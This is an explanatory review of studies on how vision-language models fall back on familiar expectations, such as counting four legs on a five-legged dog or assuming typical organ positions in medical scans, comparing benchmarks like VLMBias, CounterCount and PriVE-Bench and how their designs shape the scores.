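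The answer key may contain a few mistakes. An example in the appendix gives the correct number of bishops as three after a knight becomes a bishop, but the two sides together would then have five. Mistakes like this can't be very common, since GPT-5 later matched the key on 85% of the questions.

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 to the original five models. "Reasoning" in the table means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

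| Model | Reasoning | Chess and xiangqi pieces | Animals | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 8.68% | 9.52% | 13.88% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No | 9.03% | 0.00% | 16.59% |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.74% | 0.00% | 16.02% |
| Grok-4 | Yes | 34.72% | 2.56% | 17.71% |
| o3 | Yes | 42.71% | 0.92% | 18.50% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 44.10% | 0.18% | 20.25% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 84.72% | 4.76% | 30.72% |

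All the models with reasoning did much better on chess than the two without, but reasoning made almost no difference on the animals. GPT-5 got most of the chess questions right but missed 95% of the extra legs. This is probably because a model can describe a board in words, rank by rank, and notice a gap in the list. A horse's legs have no such order, and a model that starts from "this is a horse" is unlikely to list them. Success on one kind of subject doesn't carry over to another, so a single average hides large differences between subjects.

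Among the original five models, 92% of the wrong answers about chess were the usual number, so miscounting probably explains few of them.

### Illusions and patterned grids

The VLMBias illusions are well-known figures such as the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered versions, the two circles actually differ in size, so a model that recognises the figure and repeats the textbook answer ("they are equal") is wrong.

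The 50.87% in the table averages over the original and altered figures, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50%. Four of the five models came close to doing this. GPT-4.1, for example, was right on 92% of the originals and 5% of the altered figures. Sonnet 3.7 was the exception, with 43% on the originals and 66% on the altered figures. The average on the altered figures alone was 23.74%. If only those are counted, the average for the whole test drops from 17% to about 13%, and the share of prior answers rises from 76% to about 80%.

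The patterned grids test an expectation that comes from the image itself. Each cell contains circles or tally marks, with one in cells at the edge of the grid and more in cells towards the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, and the model has to say how many circles or marks it contains. Vo and colleagues had just invented the grids, so a model could not have learned the answer in training, although it may well have learned that patterns usually continue.

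The models gave the number that fits the pattern 43% of the time and some other wrong number 34% of the time. The second figure is far higher than for any other subject, so the models evidently had trouble with the task itself, perhaps with finding the right cell. That also makes the 43% hard to interpret, because cells at the same distance from the edge contain the same number. A model that reads the cell next to the right one will often give the answer that fits the pattern without relying on a learned expectation.

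The five subjects other than the illusions and grids all involve counting parts of familiar things. On these five, the models averaged 9% correct answers and 87% prior answers. These averages summarize how the models handled learned expectations better than the published 17% and 76%, which include the illusions and grids.

### CounterCount

Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small and covered many more subjects than VLMBias does, from mammals and insects to buildings, food, currency symbols and cartoon characters. They used Google's image model Nano Banana to generate an ordinary version of each subject, and then an altered version with the same viewpoint, lighting and background. A person checked every pair, and the researchers regenerated those that failed. The final set has 554 pairs, with altered images that include a giraffe with five heads, a hand with seven fingers, a spider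 with four legs and a Mount Fuji with four peaks. Many of the edits are larger than the single-leg or single-stripe changes in VLMBias.

Unlike Vo and colleagues, they named the subject, asking "How many legs does this parrot have?" Replacing "parrot" with "animal" barely changed the results. This doesn't contradict the drop in VLMBias, since the two studies used different subjects and models, but it does show that naming the subject doesn't always make results worse.

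In the main version, the model picks from four options: the correct number, the usual number and two others. The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes". For the main runs, they turned reasoning off and limited answers to 128 tokens, so the scores measure the models' immediate answers. Turning reasoning on for four models raised their accuracy on altered images by only about four points.

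| | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the 16 models on the unaltered images, but on the altered ones it scored well below two smaller open models, Google's Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). An ordinary counting test would therefore have ranked these models in the wrong order for unusual cases.

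The human score of 97.5% shows that the altered images have a clear answer, which is what the researchers needed it for, but it doesn't show how often one person would get them right without warning. Twenty-five people looked at each image for up to 25 seconds, and the researchers took the majority answer. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would still be right 98% of the time. The participants had also passed a qualifying round in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew that unusual counts would come up. The models had no such warning, though telling them that some images had been altered raised their accuracy by only four points.

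### How the errors divide

On the altered images, the models in CounterCount gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers and another wrong number in 11.4%. In total, 50.5% of their answers were wrong, and 77% of those wrong answers gave the usual number. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would give the usual number in a third of its errors.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the prior's effect. The two wrong options other than the usual number drew 11.4% of answers, or an average of 5.7% each. If miscounts were spread equally across all three wrong options, they would also put 5.7% of answers on the usual number, leaving about 33% of all answers attributable to the prior. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because a model can also reach the usual number by missing a single added part. Offering options matters little, because when the models had to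 complete a sentence with their own number, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the usual number 39.3% of the time.

Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when two parts were visible to 20% when seven or more were visible. Alzahrani and colleagues found no such decline on unaltered images. If the models had been counting the parts in both sets, accuracy should have fallen on both, so they were probably recalling the usual number for most of the unaltered images.

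The models also did badly on counts of zero and one, although these are the easiest. Most of those images have a part removed, and as described earlier, models gave the usual number about twice as often for removed parts as for added ones. The wording of the questions may contribute, since asking how many red cheeks a Pikachu has implies that it has some, which makes zero an odd answer.

But added parts can be just as easy to miss. All the animals in VLMBias have an extra leg, and the models overlooked nearly all of these legs. One more leg among four similar ones changes a picture much less than four more heads on a giraffe. The models tested on VLMBias were also older, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the size of the edit.

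Results in CounterCount varied widely between kinds of subject. For insects and other crawling creatures, the models were right 20% of the time and gave the usual number 73% of the time. For housing, they were right 82% of the time and gave the usual number only 9% of the time. Insect legs are thin and easily confused, but the strength of the prior probably matters too. Insects have six legs as a rule, while the number of chimneys varies from cottage to cottage, so a model has less reason to give the usual number for chimneys.

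Accuracy on altered flags can depend heavily on the choice of edit. Models got 78% of the altered flags right in CounterCount, compared with 9% in VLMBias. A typical CounterCount edit gives the Japanese flag a second red circle, while VLMBias used only flags with at least three stars or five stripes and changed the number by one. CounterCount also tested newer models, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, any reported accuracy on altered flags should include a description of the edit.

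### What altered images can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues found that image generators have trouble with unusual counts. Even a picture that passes inspection may look slightly unnatural, so a model could answer wrongly because a leg is badly drawn rather than because of learned expectations.

Several results are evidence against this being the main cause. The flags and game boards in VLMBias are drawn with code and have no such flaws, yet the models gave the usual number about as often as they did for the animals. In CounterCount, the models did well on the unaltered images, which come from the same generator as the altered ones. It also made little difference whether a model and the image generator came from the same company. On animals drawn by a Google model, Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 both gave the usual number every time.

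*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for producing new tests of this kind. One set has 100 generated pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 26 of them. The researchers then made the same kind of edit to 20 real photographs, and the model was right on six, or 30%. With only 20 photographs, the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%, so the comparison rules out a very large effect of using generated images but not a moderate one. The researchers also used an image generator to edit the photographs.

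Small edits keep the subject recognisable, which triggers the learned expectation, but they also keep the contradicting evidence small. When a model answers "four" for an Audi badge with five rings, these tests don't show whether it answered without checking the rings, failed to detect the fifth, or detected it and still answered four.

An edit that always goes in the same direction is also easy to exploit. Every altered animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg, so a model that always added one to the usual number would score 100% without counting. It would fail on unaltered animals, but there are few of those, and someone who reports only the main score would not notice. CounterCount is harder to exploit this way because its edits vary in size and direction and every altered image has an unaltered partner.

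Finally, neither test measures how often users run into the problem, because the tests consist almost entirely of unusual things, which are rare in everyday photographs.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on VLMBias have risen a good deal since the original study. In July 2026, Lan and colleagues measured 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. AnotherWrapper's *Vlmsarebiased leaderboard* (2026) lists higher published scores. As of 21 October 2026, its three entries are all for ByteDance models.

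| Model | Date | Accuracy on VLMBias |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the original five | 2025 | 17.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 30.72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | July 2026 | 60.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Mini | Listed October 2026 | 58.4% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | Listed October 2026 | 68.3% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | Listed October 2026 | 83.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 17.05% figure covers only the two counting questions (or their yes-or-no equivalents for the illusions) and gives each of the seven subjects equal weight. Lan and colleagues describe the test as "Counting and Yes/No" and do not say how they averaged, so they may have included the question about whether the subject is the normal one. The settings used for the ByteDance scores are unclear, including whether the models used reasoning or tools.

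The averaging method alone can't explain the rise, however. If every image counts equally, the illusions make up 28% of the test, and the average of the original five models goes up from 17% to about 22%. Adding the extra yes-or-no question, on which they averaged 25%, would change little. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better than that under any of these methods. The overall scores don't show whether newer models now count the legs on animals or have mainly improved on chessboards, as GPT-5 did. Some of the improvement may also come from training on the VLMBias images, which have been public since 2025, or on similar pictures.

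CounterCount is newer, and its results suggest that the problem was still common in mid-2026. It tested two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out in June and July 2026. Both scored lower on the altered images than the best open model, which scored 64.6%. The models were tested without reasoning, and leading companies have since released stronger ones.

Lan and colleagues generated 100 pictures with unusual counts, and six models scored between 14% and 26% on them in July 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, followed by GPT-5.4 with 20%. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only pictures that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong at first. (Gemini may have scored above zero because they later corrected some of the pictures and answers.) The other five models weren't used to select the pictures and did no better, so pictures that mislead one model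 tend to mislead the others too.

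## Tests of colour, material, setting and medical anatomy

VLMs are poor at counting, so their errors about five-legged dogs could reflect a problem specific to counting. If models rely on priors more generally, they should also be wrong about a blue banana, a furry mug or a heart on the right side of the chest. Researchers have tested all these kinds of subject, and models do give the usual answer to many of them, though how often depends heavily on the test's design. In July 2026, Lan and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on six tests of this general kind, and it scored 90.0% on the easiest and 22.3% on the hardest.

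### Earlier tests

WHOOPS! (2023) is a set of 500 generated pictures that defy common sense, with about 11,000 questions. HallusionBench (2024) uses yes-or-no questions and pairs of images, many of them edited by hand. Only some of the edits contradict common knowledge, and the benchmark also covers optical illusions. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduced ViLP, which pairs each question with several images. The text alone suggests the right answer for one image, but for the others, such as a zebra with spots, the model has to use the picture.

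A model can fail such a test for reasons other than relying on learned expectations. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to rule these out in *VLind-Bench* with a sequence of four checks. One of their examples is a generated picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch.

1. Given an ordinary picture, the model must judge from common sense that the statue holds a torch and not a sword.
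2. Given the altered picture, it must confirm that the statue is present and an umbrella is not.
3. Given the altered picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, it must accept the sword and reject the torch. Some models resist contradicting common sense even when the text tells them to.
4. Given the altered picture without that sentence, it must again accept the sword and reject the torch.

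Each check contains a true and a false statement, and the model has to judge both correctly. The last check measures reliance on the prior and counts only if the model has passed the other three. Lee and colleagues applied the four checks to 302 scenarios with 2,274 altered pictures. They found that every model except GPT-4o relied heavily on priors, and that models built on larger language models relied on them less.

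The chain rules out missing knowledge, failure to recognise the subject and reluctance to contradict common sense, but it doesn't rule out failure to detect the one detail that matters. In this example, the second check covers the statue but not the sword. A model that can't make out what the statue is holding would still pass the first three checks, because the text supplies the answer in the third, but fail the fourth.

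These older tests are now fairly easy for a good model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.0% on VLind-Bench, 81.6% on HallusionBench and 70.3% on ViLP. Each test has its own scoring rules.

### Questions that contain the wrong answer

Lee and colleagues mention a picture of a red banana and a yellow apple, with the question "Is the banana yellow?" Models often answer yes. The error may come from a learned association between bananas and yellow, from deference to the wording of the question, or from mixing up the colours of the two fruits. A yes-or-no question that contains a false statement therefore tests deference to the text as well as reliance on priors. VLind-Bench detects the simplest form of deference, because a model that agrees with every statement fails the first check.

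Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *CDH-Bench* how much question format can matter by asking the same models about the same images in two formats. They generated 300 pairs of ordinary and altered images. A third of the pairs differ in a count, a third in an attribute such as colour or material, and a third in a relation, such as a mouse hunting a cat.

The researchers asked the same yes-or-no question about both images in a pair, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" In their published examples, the correct answer is "yes" for the ordinary image and "no" for the altered one. A model that tends to say "yes" will therefore do well on ordinary images and badly on altered ones, just as a model that relies on priors would. A model that tends to say "no" will show the reverse. Chen and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 87.7% of the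 ordinary images and 90.3% of the altered ones.

The other format offered four options, including the usual answer. Average accuracy on altered images was 75.2% with yes-or-no questions and 66.9% with four options, and the accuracy gap between ordinary and altered images grew from 16.4 to 25.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that models fall back on the usual answer more often when it is listed beside the correct one. But random guessing is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 25% of the time with four options. If models pick at random whenever they can't identify the correct answer, correcting for guessing gives a gap of about 33 points in the first format and 34 in the second. Models probably don't guess at random, but the raw figures are still only weak evidence that the four options made them rely more on priors.

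Some of the four-option questions also lead the model in the opposite direction. For example, "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" implies that something is odd, which helps the model with the six-fingered hand but misleads it about the ordinary one. This makes the gap look smaller.

The next table gives averages for the eight models on the four-option questions, calculated from their individual scores.

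| Type of change | Ordinary images: correct | Altered images: correct | Altered images: usual answer | Altered images: other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, material and other attributes | 93.9% | 65.1% | 30.7% | 4.3% |
| Counts | 88.5% | 62.1% | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| Relations | 95.5% | 73.6% | 20.3% | 6.2% |

Models gave the usual answer more often for attributes than for counts, and made fewer other errors. This is good evidence that the effect isn't confined to counting. Chen and colleagues describe counting as the most persistent difficulty, but the models' low accuracy on it here comes partly from ordinary miscounts. The figure for attributes may be somewhat too high, because a picture can't fully settle some of those questions, such as one about the density of a piece of foam.

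Individual models differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 81.7% of the altered images with four options, and GPT-5.4 mini on 53.3%.

### Unexpected objects and odd materials

SABRE-Prior, the test by Lan and colleagues that includes the chair with five legs, has three other parts, each with 100 cases. In the first, an image model replaces an object in a busy scene with one that doesn't belong there. In the second, it gives a familiar object the wrong material, such as fur on a ceramic mug. The third consists of leading questions about things the picture doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed box. Each question offers three plausible answers and "unknown", which is always correct.

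| Model | Unexpected object | Odd material | Part count | Leading question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 40% | 17% | 58% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% | 52% | 17% | 17% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3% | 46% | 14% | 29% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 52% | 26% | 11% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 28% | 20% | 23% | 18.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 4% | 28% | 16% | 23% | 17.8% |

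The scores for unexpected objects are so low partly because the scoring rule is strict. In one edited picture, a bagel replaces a roll of masking tape on a warehouse shelf. Lan and colleagues asked whether the tape was visible and whether the bagel was visible, in both the original and the edited picture. A model had to get all four answers right, which random guessing would achieve about 6% of the time.

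In the edited pictures, the models reported the new object 72% of the time on average, but they also reported the original object 88% of the time, although it was gone. A habit of saying "yes" can't explain this, because the same models reported the new object in only 21% of the original pictures, where it was also absent. The researchers chose replacements that resemble the originals, but the resemblance between a roll of tape and a bagel should cause mistakes in both directions. The main difference is that tape belongs in a warehouse and a bagel doesn't. The way the researchers selected their cases may exaggerate the contrast, but it is still one of the clearer signs that a setting alone can produce a prior answer.

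The leading questions differ from the other three parts because the picture lacks the evidence needed to answer, rather than contradicting the expected answer. They resemble the tests in which Asadi and colleagues supplied no image. Four of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first overall because of this part. On the average of the other three, it ranks third, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6.

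All four parts, like the part counts described earlier, keep only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong at first, so the scores don't measure how often a model fails on odd pictures in general. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and the researchers keep only the 100 it missed, it will score close to zero on the finished test despite having been right 90% of the time. Other models' scores depend on how much their errors overlap with Gemini's. The researchers also turned reasoning off where they could and allowed only very short answers. They present the result as a stress test for finding weaknesses, not as a general ranking of models.

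### Prompts that state the usual fact

PriVE-Bench contains 1,469 altered images covering five kinds of subject. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 on it, the model's score fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones. The researchers removed expected parts of objects, changed counts, rearranged fashion logos, altered familiar properties of everyday objects and edited brain scans. The table shows averages across eight models.

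| Subject | Original images: correct | Altered images: correct | Altered images: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Counts | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Everyday objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

Here, counts were much the hardest, unlike in CDH-Bench. The average for GPT-5 also conceals opposite results. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 15.1% on counts but rose from 72.6% to 85.1% on everyday objects. (Sun and colleagues call the everyday objects "industry", but they did not test factory inspection.)

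The main prompts in PriVE-Bench drew attention to the usual fact before asking about the image. A model that gives the usual answer may be relying on what it learned in training, on what the user has just told it, or both. Sun and colleagues worded the prompts this way so that every model faced the same explicit conflict. They warn that the results don't describe ordinary use.

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested how a stated expectation affects models' answers about medical images. They told three models that an image probably showed unusual anatomy, suggested a particular unusual answer, and instructed them to answer differently only if the image gave direct evidence against it. On images of unusual anatomy, where the suggestion was correct, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95%. On ordinary images, where the suggestion was wrong, its accuracy fell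 from 80% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed almost as much, and Llama 4 Maverick's much less.

That prompt was more forceful than a reminder of what is usual, because it recommended an answer for the image. Still, its effect shows that one sentence in a prompt can change accuracy by tens of points and even make a model do better on unusual cases than on ordinary ones. The size of the drop in PriVE-Bench therefore can't be attributed to training alone.

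### Unusual bodies

Mayer and colleagues cite estimates that about one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, and about one in 10,000 has organs arranged as a mirror image. A model that reported two separate kidneys for every patient would miss every horseshoe kidney, but those errors would affect only about 0.2% of people and would be hard to notice in its overall accuracy.

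The researchers collected 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of ordinary anatomy. The images include X-rays, ultrasound, photographs and several kinds of scan. They come from real patients, so flaws in generated images cannot explain the models' errors. The questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on, required no diagnosis.

| | Ordinary anatomy: correct | Unusual anatomy: correct | Unusual anatomy: usual answer |
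|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students (average) | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

Across all 25 models, average accuracy fell from 71% to 28%. For patients whose kidneys were fused, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. For hands or feet with extra digits, they answered "five" 74% of the time. The results for individual conditions are less certain than the totals, since 34 questions share the 100 unusual images.

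The last two rows help to separate medical skill from reliance on typical anatomy. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma with the same architecture, was 26 percentage points more accurate than Gemma on ordinary anatomy but four points less accurate on unusual anatomy. If the errors came only from a lack of medical knowledge, MedGemma should have done better on both. One comparison can't show what its training changed, but its advantage on ordinary images could come largely from knowing what is typical. In the Qwen3-VL family, model size made little difference to accuracy on unusual anatomy. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, scored 25.0%, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 25.9%.

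Mayer and colleagues also asked the models simply whether they could see anything atypical. Most models said yes to the majority of the images, including the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged nearly all of the unusual images, but named the relevant abnormality in only 34.1% of those it flagged. (Some of the ordinary images may have contained other abnormalities.)

### Organ positions in flipped scans

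In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) separated reliance on typical anatomy from poor vision more directly. They took 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans, rotated and flipped them at random, and asked GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro whether one organ was above, below, left or right of another. All four models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

The researchers then scored the left-or-right answers again, this time against where the organs lie in a standard body. GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time and standard anatomy 75.7% of the time. Pixtral showed the same pattern more weakly, at 50.8% and 57.4%. Janus Pro stayed near 50% on both measures, so there is no sign that it relied on anatomy.

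A second experiment tested whether the models could judge positions without the organs' names. Wolf and colleagues placed letters or coloured dots on the two organs. GPT-4o scored 59.7% when the question included both the names and the letters, and over 85% when it included only the letters. The slices and letters were of the same kind in both cases, so the names must have caused most of the difference. GPT-4o could compare two positions but often failed to do so when the question named the organs.

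Janus Pro, by contrast, had trouble judging positions even without a scan. It scored only 67.0% with the dots alone and 68.3% when a plain white background replaced the scan. GPT-4o and Janus Pro had nearly identical scores on the original question, so that question alone would not have revealed the difference.

The size of the anatomical effect is somewhat uncertain because radiologists usually say "right" to mean the patient's right, which appears on the left of a standard scan. The researchers told the models to answer from the image, but a model that followed the radiologists' convention could still lose points. The convention can't explain why all four models also scored about 50% overall, since that figure includes the questions about above and below.

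### Poor medical vision

Low accuracy on altered medical images often comes from both problems, as with the brain scans in PriVE-Bench. An MRI scanner can produce several types of image of the same brain that differ in which tissues look bright. Sun and colleagues copied the tumour region from one type of scan into another type from the same patient. A model that uses the image should detect that the region doesn't match the tissue around it, while one that relies on a prior will treat the whole scan as one type.

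The models gave that usual answer 59.2% of the time on the altered scans. But they were right on only 53.4% of the originals, so many of them probably couldn't do the task. Gemma-3-12B was right more often on the altered scans (66.8%) than on the originals (31.1%), the opposite of what reliance on the usual answer would produce. Sun and colleagues point out that the test doesn't involve diagnosis or imitate a real scan.

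In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison that helps in judging how much of the problem is poor vision. They asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a given disease was visible, and then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A model that had answered correctly for the first X-ray should change its answer if the finding was present in only one of the two, and otherwise keep it.

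| System | Changed its answer when the finding differed | Changed its answer when the finding was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier without text | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma-4 kept nearly half of its correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray. A simple classifier that receives no text kept about 40%, so much of Gemma-4's failure may come from the difficulty of reading X-rays rather than from answering without the image. LLaVA-Med, by contrast, answered "yes" to every question whatever the image. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

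This study also shows how the choice of questions can let a model score well without using the image. In one group of 452 questions, every finding was present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8% on this group, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4 scored with the X-rays. On another group, where the finding was present in slightly under half of the cases, the text-only model scored 46.4%.

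### From anatomy to clinical decisions

All of these studies measured performance on test questions, not errors in patient care. Mayer and colleagues say that their main results do not directly show that models do worse on clinically relevant tasks for patients with unusual anatomy. As a first step towards testing this, they wrote questions about 70 of their images in which the right decision depended on the anatomy. One question, about an ultrasound scan of a pregnancy, asked whether a single resuscitation team would be enough for the delivery, which it would not be for twins or triplets.

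The pattern reversed, with GPT-5 right on 88.6% of the cases with unusual anatomy and only 22.9% of the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also did much better on the unusual cases. The models' written reasoning suggested that they tended to pick the more cautious option, such as calling another team or ordering further tests, rather than that they had become better at recognising anatomy. In these questions, caution was correct only when the anatomy was unusual. Averaged over both groups, GPT-5 scored about 56%, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 61% and Llama 4 Maverick about 49%. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 50%.

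The researchers describe this test as small and sensitive to wording, but its results suggest that the harm from a prior depends on what the user asks. A model that expects two kidneys may miss a fused one when asked to count them, and may recommend unnecessary tests for a healthy patient when asked what to do next.

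## Experiments that separate priors from inability to see or count

A model that outputs "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may have recalled the usual number, or it may have failed to detect the fifth leg and guessed four as the safest answer. Better vision should help only in the second case, because in the first the model isn't using the visual information it already has.

### The case for weak vision and weak counting

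VLMs miscount even when there is no usual number to recall. *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs* (Le, Irawan and Vo, 2026) tested ten open models, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, on counting between 3 and 12 plain circles, squares or triangles in 32 layouts. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 50.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Enlarging the circles raised the average from 39% to 53%. The models averaged 18% in the 14 layouts where the shapes touched or nearly touched, compared with 43% in the other layouts. Models may have the same trouble with the legs of a walking animal, which often overlap, and the stripes of a flag, which touch.

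Models have even more trouble counting larger numbers of objects. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports a test with 10 to 20 target objects per image. In flat scenes, GPT-4o counted them correctly 12% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 8.5%, while a random choice among the 11 possible numbers would be right 9% of the time. A chessboard has about 32 pieces, and having six kinds of them makes counting harder too. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports that models count reliably when all the shapes are of one type but often fail when two or more types appear together.

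A model that miscounts the objects in an image may still see them well. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that counted characters in a text perfectly up to 99 but failed almost completely on images with more than 49 objects, the most it had seen in training. The researchers attribute the failure to converting a perceived quantity into a number word.

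Suppose a model can't tell whether a dog has four legs or five, but knows that nearly all dogs have four. By Bayes' rule, it should answer four. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if models were simply bad at counting, their errors would be spread over many numbers, whereas 77% of the errors in CounterCount were the usual number. This is a good argument against the explanation that models simply report their miscounts, but it doesn't rule out that they replace doubtful counts with the usual number.

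Models may rely on priors even when counting plain shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never counted 11 shapes correctly but was right 20% of the time for 12, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was never right for 7, 8, 9 or 11. Le and colleagues suggest that models fall back on numbers that are common in text when the image is unclear to them. If so, priors can affect even tests without a familiar subject.

Weak counting alone can't explain the results on animals, however. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took both tests. It was right on 34% of the crowded shapes, and on 14% in its worst layout. When Vo and colleagues asked it about the legs of altered animals, it was right once in 546 questions. Small numbers didn't help either. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that VLMs are accurate up to four or five objects, yet the five leading models in VLMBias were right on only 1.0% of the questions about three-legged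 birds, compared with 2.5% for five-legged mammals. (Vo and colleagues suspect that thin bird legs are harder to detect.)

Expectation therefore contributes to the wrong answers, but the models may also have lacked enough visual evidence to answer correctly without it. Researchers can test this by weakening the expectation while keeping the parts to be counted visible. A model's answers should then become correct if it had enough visual evidence, or vary among other wrong numbers if it didn't.

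### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues removed the surroundings that make each subject easy to recognise. They used a segmentation program to cut out the animals and logos, and cropped the animals to the part with the legs. A language model redrew the flags. For the other subjects, scripts removed the background or changed the figure to look quite different from the familiar original. The table shows the results before and after these changes.

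| Model | Correct | Prior answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 40.7% | 76.8% → 40.0% | 7.2% → 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.6% → 42.5% | 76.6% → 39.7% | 6.8% → 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% → 39.7% | 76.6% → 32.7% | 9.5% → 27.6% |
| o3 | 18.5% → 35.3% | 74.8% → 34.6% | 6.7% → 30.1% |
| o4-mini | 20.3% → 32.5% | 73.7% → 28.5% | 6.1% → 39.0% |
| Average | 17.1% → 38.1% | 75.7% → 35.1% | 7.3% → 26.7% |

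Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background leads models to the prior answer, and the fall in the bias rate supports this. But only about half of the lost prior answers were replaced by correct ones, and the rest by other wrong numbers, as we would expect if the models count poorly. The proportion varied a lot between models. The gain in accuracy was 70% of the fall in prior answers for Sonnet 3.7 and 27% for o4-mini.

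The gain in accuracy may also overstate the effect of priors, because cropping makes the task easier. The legs fill more of the picture, and the model no longer has to find a small badge on a whole car. The early trials in which o4-mini counted four stripes on an Adidas logo against plain white have the same weakness. The illusions use yes-or-no questions, so a model that stops giving the expected answer is automatically correct. However, a segmentation program can cut off part of a leg, and an isolated shape can be hard to interpret, so the editing may cause some of the new errors.

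Vo and colleagues showed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a much smaller model, pictures of mammals with four or five legs, and it answered "four" 99.4% of the time. Cropping the pictures to the legs cut that to 78.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 49.7% to 42.0%. As a control without a familiar subject, they asked the model to count four or five plain rectangles, and it was right 65.5% of the time. It had difficulty telling four from five even without a prior, so weakening the prior was not enough to make it answer correctly. Its vision encoder's output did contain information about the number of legs, so the difficulty wasn't simply an inability to see them.

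### Blurring the subject

Alzahrani and colleagues made the subject of each image harder to recognize by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which stayed sharp and at their original size. The blur radius was 48 pixels on images 480 pixels wide. Across 16 models, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points.

Nearly all the answers that stopped matching the prior therefore became correct, at least on balance. Random guessing among the other three options would have made only a third of them correct. The counted parts were no larger or sharper than before, so for these answers the models must already have had enough detail to count. However, a sharp patch in a blurred picture shows the model where to look, which may account for some of the gain.

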